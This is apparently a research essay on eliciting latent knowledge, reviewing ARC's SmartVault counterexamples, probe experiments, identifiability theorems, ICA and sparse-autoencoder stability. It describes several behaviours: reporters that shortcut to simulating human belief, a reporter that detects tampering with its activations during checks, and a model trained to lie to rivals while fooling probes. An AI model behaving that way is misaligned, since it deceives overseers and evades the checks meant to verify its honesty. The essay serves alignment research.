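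Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and hours later the picture tears. A direct translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. A human simulator can answer only after the predictor has computed whether the picture tears, because this affects what the person will believe, so the human simulator's penalty is higher.

In their counterexample, a thief rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, then steals the diamond only if the theft would go unnoticed. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, that result is enough to establish that the person will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that the person will believe it is. If computing the tampering takes 10 units of work and computing the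 theft takes 60, this reporter does 10 units and the direct translator does 60. The bad reporter's answers are all correct on the training data, so if its shortcut ever saves work there, the penalty on computation can favour it.

This counterexample depends on the order of computation, which can differ from the order of causes. We can know who will win a rigged election before we know how anyone will vote, but votes still come before results in the causal graph of elections. Likewise, the diamond's location is still upstream of the belief in the vault's causal graph, even though the rigged camera makes the location irrelevant that night. The shortcut also combines the diamond with the belief, so it isn't a recovered variable. A rule that chooses a single variable by its place in the causal graph would avoid this counterexample, if the owner had the graph.

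### What recovered variables would add to ARC's proposals

The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new approaches and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample to each main type of proposal. Several of the counterexamples rely on a predictor that does not store a particular fact in any fixed place.

One proposal was to let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. ARC replies that a predictor might store facts as a list of sentences in some internal language, where each fact's position depends on the order of derivation. No small, fixed set would then reliably include the fact about the diamond. If the reporter can instead select which activations to read, it can again use the shortcut with the rigged camera.

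Another proposal was to test the reporter by intervention. The developers find the smallest change to the predictor's state that switches the reporter's answer from "there" to "gone", rerun the predictor's later steps, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that monitors one activation. While that activation looks normal, the reporter simulates a human. If someone has altered it, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and answers as a person would about it.

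A third proposal was to penalize reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. Suppose a thief takes one second to raise a fake picture, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth attempt takes about 0.002 seconds and happens entirely between two frames. A direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "there". ARC objects that if the predictor stores sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only a little but changes the meaning a lot.

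A strong recovery theorem would exclude the predictors in these counterexamples. If each factor has its own learned variable, up to order and a continuous rescaling, then the network always represents the diamond in the same variable, which changes continuously with the factor. The owner can also change one variable directly and run the model forward, without using a trained reporter that could detect the change. In an ordinary scene, changing the diamond variable should change the next frame and the reading from a pressure plate under the diamond, while changing the belief variable should change what the person says but not the plate reading. People can check these effects without labelling any cases of undetectable tampering.

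ARC does not make this argument, but it may be the most useful contribution that recovering the factors could make to ELK. The argument assumes that the model correctly predicts the effects of such changes, and that the diamond variable keeps its meaning during kinds of tampering absent from the training data. Continuity is also limited because, as ARC points out, even honest answers may sometimes change abruptly. For example, a tiny change in a ball's momentum can make a large difference to where the ball is a few seconds later.

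### Extrapolating to better evaluators

Some entrants wanted to improve the labels instead. People could judge each night from the footage, then again after more study, and again after a scientific investigation. Developers would train a reporter on these increasingly careful judgements and hope that it extrapolates to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replies that the reporter may learn to simulate an evaluator better than any in the training data, and that a thief can still fool this evaluator.

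Developers can make this less likely by tagging each label with the evaluator's quality, so that the reporter has to learn how judgements change with quality. They can then give it a tag for higher quality than any in the data. But ARC expects such a reporter to behave badly when given tags that could never have occurred in training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this idea. A language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. When the answer was wrong, simulated evaluators gave a reward of 1 for rejecting it and a reward of s, their suggestibility, for agreeing with it. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and each prompt stated the evaluator's level. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, which the model had not seen in training.

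The model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the tags. Shuffled tags gave no improvement. However, the effect appeared in only six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model still tended to agree, as the original model did. The extrapolation was also fairly easy, because rejecting wrong answers already earned the most reward whenever s was below 1.

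The team's other experiment is closer to ARC's worry, because all the training examples were bad. The researchers trained a model on politically slanted articles, each tagged with its slant, and then asked for "unbiased" ones. This raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the tags recovered only part of an ability it already had. No evaluator knows of undetectable tampering in the SmartVault, so the reporter might have no comparable ability to recover.

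### Probes trained on easy cases

The theorems leave open how often labels from easy cases select the right variable in practice. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. The team trained 96 language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The team then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe could track either the correct answer or the model's own output, which agree for Alice and differ for Bob.

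The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the hard questions, probes trained to predict Bob's answers averaged 0.53 at identifying the truth, and probes trained on the truth in Alice's contexts averaged 0.87. The best method trained only on Alice's easy questions closed 75% of this gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. It closed 89% of the gap when the questions did not also get harder.

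These results are encouraging, but it is easier to rule out that a probe tracks the model's output than that it tracks what a careful person believes. Mallen and colleagues could score the probes only because they knew the answers to the hard questions, so a probe for what a well-informed person believes would have passed the same test.

Probes on middle layers usually tracked the truth, while probes on later layers were less predictable. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer where a probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over guessing, measured on the kind of data the probe was trained on. This rule resembles the proposal to penalize downstream variables, and both can fail by reading from too early in the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of one model, the direction for whether a sentence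 is affirmative or negated explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, while the general truth direction explained only about 10%.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found reasonable generalization from limited supervision and presents probes as a promising approach to ELK. But a later experiment reproduced the ambiguity in the table almost exactly. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game requires are always opposite with a rival but the same with an ally, so labels from conversations with an ally cannot show which of the two a probe has found.

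One model, Gemma-2-9B, learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained on the final layer with only ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, meaning it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still present in the network, but the labels from ally conversations had picked out the answer the model was required to give. Probes trained only on ally conversations also reached 1.000 at some earlier layers, which is consistent with the advice to read earlier layers.

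Testing a probe on more easy cases does not reveal the problem. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes on the same Llama model both scored perfectly on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Training on both kinds of conversation requires correct labels for cases where the model lies, and the SmartVault's owner does not have them for undetectable tampering. The successful probe was also trained on about twice as many examples, and because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have read a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. But no model in that version learned to deceive reliably, so that version does not reproduce the main result.

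Since human labels cause part of the trouble, some researchers have tried training models without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with this method scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels. In the vault example, however, consistency can't distinguish the truth from what a careful person believes, because those beliefs may be just as consistent.

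*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested both unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy labelled tasks. The researchers gave models correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one solution at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense usually lowered it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods tend to find whatever is most prominent in the model's representation. If so, the methods are much more likely to confuse truth with a person's agreement than with punctuation.

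On a set of political statements, nearly all the methods matched the speaker's political leaning better than factual accuracy, even with a prompt about accuracy. Easy labels worked better in a test of telling malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, a probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67.

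Combining unsupervised methods with easy labels sometimes helped, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would rely on these methods where they have no correct labels to check the results against.

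## How closely trained networks match the theorems

The true factors can help the SmartVault's owner only if the vault's network has recovered them. The theorems assume unlimited data, a training objective at its exact optimum and a world that meets every condition. Real training uses a finite dataset and stops short of the optimum, and the real world may not meet the conditions.

Researchers can compare trained networks with each other, with the known factors used to generate synthetic data, or with concepts that people have labelled. Networks can agree with each other without having found the true factors, and a match with the true factors doesn't show what people would call them. Only the comparison with human concepts provides evidence about the translation map.

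### Almost equal predictions, different representations

For LeJEPA, a small excess loss guarantees a small error. Classifiers and language models trained in the usual way have no such guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is

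p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

In a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token, a word or part of a word. Earlier work showed that an invertible linear map converts one such network's f into another's if the two networks give exactly the same probabilities and their vectors have the same number of dimensions and vary enough to span the whole space.

This can fail completely if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Suppose two networks classify a photograph of a cat, and both give "cat" the same probability, about 0.9999. The first gives "dog" a probability of 10⁻⁴ and "truck" 10⁻⁸, and the second does the reverse. If the correct label is "cat", they have the same loss on this photograph. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is only about 0.0009. But the vectors determine the logarithms of the probabilities, and the log odds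 of "dog" against "truck" are +9.2 in the first network and −9.2 in the second. The photograph therefore lies on the dog side of one representation and the truck side of the other.

Nielsen and colleagues turn this idea into a proof by shuffling the answer vectors, moving the inputs to match, and making the answer vectors longer. In their simulation, the KL divergence between two networks fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear alignment, never rose above 0.001.

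They also trained classifiers repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is a weaker result than the theorem, because the networks' predictions were not close (the KL divergence was above 1.1). The representations also had only two dimensions, which leaves little room to arrange ten classes.

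A stricter measure of distance, which takes unlikely answers into account, does give a guarantee. If two networks are within ε on this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a difference of 1 means no similarity. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00012. Even the two-dimensional CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for it to apply. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks learned more similar representations. All these results compare networks with each other, not with the true factors.

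### Consistent and correct representations

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give separate definitions for consistency between networks and agreement with the world. Let f₁ and f₂ be the representations from two training runs, and let h be an allowed transformation, such as a rotation. The representation is statistically near-identifiable if, for any two optimal runs, some h satisfies

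‖f₁ − h∘f₂‖ ≤ ε

It is structurally near-identifiable if, for every optimal run f, some h satisfies

‖h∘f − z‖ ≤ ε

where z is the list of true factors. The double bars stand for the largest distance over all inputs, so a small average error isn't enough.

If a robot learns the mixtures a and b every time we train it, its representation is perfectly consistent across runs, but no variable represents the cup alone. Accurate runs, however, must be consistent, because if two runs are each within ε of the true factors after a rotation, they are within 2ε of each other after a rotation.

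The tolerance ε covers the differences that remain between perfect solutions, not the effects of unfinished training, because both definitions assume unlimited data and an exact optimum. Nelson and colleagues leave finite data and imperfect training to future work, so their theorems do not remove the problem that Nielsen's team found.

What the theorems do provide is a guarantee for layers in the middle of a network. Suppose an encoder f turns an image into learned variables and a decoder g turns these into an output. Training fixes the output g(f(x)), but different pairs of f and g could produce it. If g preserved all distances, the distances between outputs would fix the distances between the learned variables, leaving only a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If g stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the tolerance is

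ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on L. The square root makes this a demanding condition. For L = 0.01, the root is about 0.14, and reducing L a hundredfold to 0.0001 only reduces it to about 0.014.

In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the team could control this distortion by choosing the activation function. Less distortion made pairs of networks agree better, as the theorem predicts. L is hard to measure in a large network, although common regularization methods may keep it small.

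### Independent component analysis after training

To remove the remaining rotation, Nelson and colleagues apply ICA to the learned variables of a finished network. They first rescale the variables so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a step called whitening. ICA then looks for the least Gaussian directions. If the representation was consistent up to a linear map with tolerance ε, the result is consistent up to order and sign with tolerance

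ε′ = Kε + K′ε²

so a small error stays small if the constants K and K′ are moderate. The method would not suit LeJEPA, which deliberately makes its learned variables Gaussian.

The team tested consistency on pairs of networks with the same design and data. They measured the average distance between each pair's representations as a share of the representation's diameter. For two masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, the distance was 0.197 when the team aligned the representations only by reordering the variables and changing their signs. The best rotation, found by comparing the two networks' outputs on the same inputs, reduced it to 0.109. ICA, applied without such a comparison, reduced it to 0.145, achieving 59% of the possible improvement. For two small Pythia language models, ICA achieved only 25% of the possible improvement, and even the best linear map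 left a distance of 0.131.

Getting from consistency to the true factors requires assuming that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the mixing function nearly preserves distances, and that the autoencoder reconstructs its input perfectly. The assumption about distances is less restrictive than the discussion of Liouville's theorem might suggest, because images have many more pixels than factors. For example, when a white square slides across a black background, each small step turns the same number of pixels white on one side and black on the other, wherever the square is, so the image traces a curved path through the space of images at constant speed. If the square's size also varies, a step changes more pixels for a large square than for a small one, and the guarantee gets weaker as the range of sizes grows.

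The team compared learned variables with known factors on four image datasets, three rendered and one of a real robot set-up. Modularity measures how far each learned variable depends on a single factor. Explicitness measures how much information the variables contain about the factors, and compactness measures how far each factor is confined to a single variable. The table gives averages over the four datasets. The middle three methods in the table were designed for disentanglement.

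| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

ICA greatly improves the plain autoencoder, but a modularity of 0.65 is still far from one variable per factor. The researchers also used the true factors to select the best version of each model, which is impossible for a network whose factors are unknown.

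Their largest test used OpenPhenom, a masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether disabling a gene changed the cells, but images also differ between microscopes, laboratories and batches. The team trained classifiers to recognize cells with a disabled gene and tested them on plates of cells left out of training. The average AUROC over the six genes reported was 0.69 with the original variables, 0.72 after whitening and 0.73 after whitening and ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.70.

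The random rotation is a useful control because rotating the whitened variables doesn't change the information in them. The classifiers use decision trees, which split on one variable at a time, so the classifiers do better when the relevant information is concentrated in a few variables. This test comes closer to the translation map, since "someone disabled this gene" is a distinction people draw. But nobody knows the cell's true factors, so the gain can show that the new variables are more useful but can't show that they are correct.

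ICA has a more basic limitation, which Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues had already pointed out in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022). ICA looks for independent variables, but many concepts occur together. In one of their examples, a classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. With such data, ICA may fail to separate darkness from jack-o'-lanterns.

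Leemann and colleagues instead look for directions that correspond to separate changes in the image. The stricter version of their method requires that no two factors affect the same pixel in the same scene, which is a stronger condition than DSReg's requirement of distinct footprints. The milder version lets factors affect the same pixels if the changes they cause are perpendicular. Both can recover dependent factors, and in tests with known factors they matched the truth up to 29% better than competing methods. But both versions require the network's representation to already be a linear function of the factors.

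### What next-token prediction recovers

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the linear result for language models to networks of different sizes. It proves that if two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities, the parts of their representations that affect those probabilities are the same up to a linear map. The rest of each representation can differ in any way.

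This helps explain why simple geometric patterns appear in many language models. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in every model with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. Likewise, a linear probe can tell whether a text is in English either in all of these models or in none. The theorem compares models with each other and requires their next-token probabilities to be exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which is when models with nearly equal predictions can have very different internal representations.

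Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a claim about concepts. In their model of language, hidden concepts with a limited number of values generate both the text x and the next token. A network that predicts the next token perfectly then has a representation of approximately this form:

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values, and A and b are fixed. With two concepts, "the text is in French" and "the text is formal", there are four combinations. At best, the network represents how likely each combination is given the text, rather than which one is true.

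Unlike most recovery theorems, this one allows the text to leave some uncertainty about the concepts. But the text and the next token together must nearly determine them. The tokens used in the proof must also differ in what they reveal about the concepts, because A is built from those differences, but they must differ only slightly.

The formula also doesn't let us recover every probability, because A cannot be inverted. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a representation typically has a few thousand numbers. The remaining result is that a linear classifier can separate pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. In simulations with known concepts, such classifiers became more accurate as the observations revealed more about the concepts.

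The theorem assumes that human concepts are the hidden variables that generate text. The hopeful view depends on the same assumption, that concepts are the true factors behind the data, so the theorem cannot be used to defend it. The assumption may be more plausible for language, because people write text using their own concepts, but that reason doesn't apply to a predictor trained on a vault's sensors.

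The team then tested real models on human concepts, using 27 pairs of inputs that differ in one concept, as "king" and "queen" differ in gender. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, the direction for each concept lined up much more closely with the classifier for that concept than with the others. This supports the theorem only modestly, because the researchers used the same pairs to find the directions and train the classifiers, and unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular anyway.

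### Sparse autoencoders across runs and sizes

If concepts are directions, one way to find them without labels is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites a network's internal activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a dictionary of thousands. People then look at what activates each direction, or feature, and try to name it. The owner of the vault might hope to find a feature for "diamond" this way.

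*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that SAEs, like labels and filtered datasets, cannot reliably separate features that always occur together without further assumptions. In practice, different SAEs also learn different features for less obvious reasons.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close counterpart in the other SAE. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, two SAEs shared 30% of their features. On the smaller Pythia-160M, with 32,000 features, they shared 42%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it.

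Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its nearest counterpart in another SAE activated on short strings of letters inside longer words. So an owner who finds no diamond feature can't conclude that the network lacks the concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what happens to the features that disappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, which levelled off at about 8%. The features reappeared more consistently than Paulo and Belrose's partly because the model and the dictionary were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

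The unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. This resembles the problem of the cup and the knife, where many pairs of variables span the same plane. To test the explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. Such mixing can therefore cause instability, though the test doesn't show that it causes all the instability in real models.

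Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features more often concerned letter strings and punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings. But unstable features were rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so their low average effect is not very reassuring for a concept like theft, which may matter on only a few nights.

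Stability also depends on the choice of method. An older type of SAE had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize consistency, and report a score of 0.80 between runs on language-model activations with suitable design choices. This score is the average correlation between matched features, not the percentage of features that were the same. On synthetic data with known features, consistency was a good guide to whether the features had been recovered correctly.

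The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted features from a large SAE into a small one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the small dictionary was incomplete. But when they trained another SAE on the large one's features, many of these broke down into combinations of features like those in the small SAE, so they were not basic units either. They suggest choosing a size to suit the task, so the list of "concepts" depends partly on the person using the tool.

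Most of these studies compare SAEs with each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues instead compared SAE features with human concepts, again using their 27 pairs. They trained a classifier for each concept and looked for the SAE feature that best matched its output. For all four types of SAE, the average correlation was below 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. Picking the best of many features makes these scores higher than they would be for a feature chosen in advance.

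A feature can have a convincing description even when the network has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared in other runs. Checking consistency across runs can therefore expose some false discoveries that have plausible descriptions.

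### Fractured representations

Some researchers think the problem is more fundamental than the choice of directions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's entire output. The activity of each internal unit can also be displayed as a picture.

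Two networks produce practically identical images of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The other was trained with ordinary gradient descent to copy the finished skull. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides remain unrelated until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole image.

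Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate pieces implement one concept, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They think this disorder is unlikely to be just another case of rotated variables, like a and b, because it remained when they viewed the units along different axes and when they changed the weights in random directions.

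The comparison is mainly between networks, but judging one to be better organized relies on human concepts such as "mouth". Picbreeder's users may have favoured networks that varied in ways people find natural, so the result doesn't show that an automatic method would find the same structure. Each network also learned only one image. Training on millions of skulls might make a network more likely to represent symmetry once, but the researchers leave this open.

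Their evidence from large models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. A later image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. Such errors suggest that the networks use separate mechanisms for one skill, but they don't show how the networks work inside, and a later model may answer correctly while still using separate mechanisms.

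A fractured network might use one variable for the diamond in daylight and another when the lights are off. Labels from daytime footage would pick out the daytime variable, which could match every label but be useless to the vault's owner at night. A strong recovery theorem would rule out this split.

Fracture would also make it harder to test variables by changing them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as ones that can match on all observed data but differ in the effects they predict for interventions. If the owner changed the daytime variable to "gone", the model might still predict a reading from the pressure plate as if the diamond were there, because another part of the network produces that prediction. The owner could then wrongly reject a variable that does track the diamond, at least during the day.
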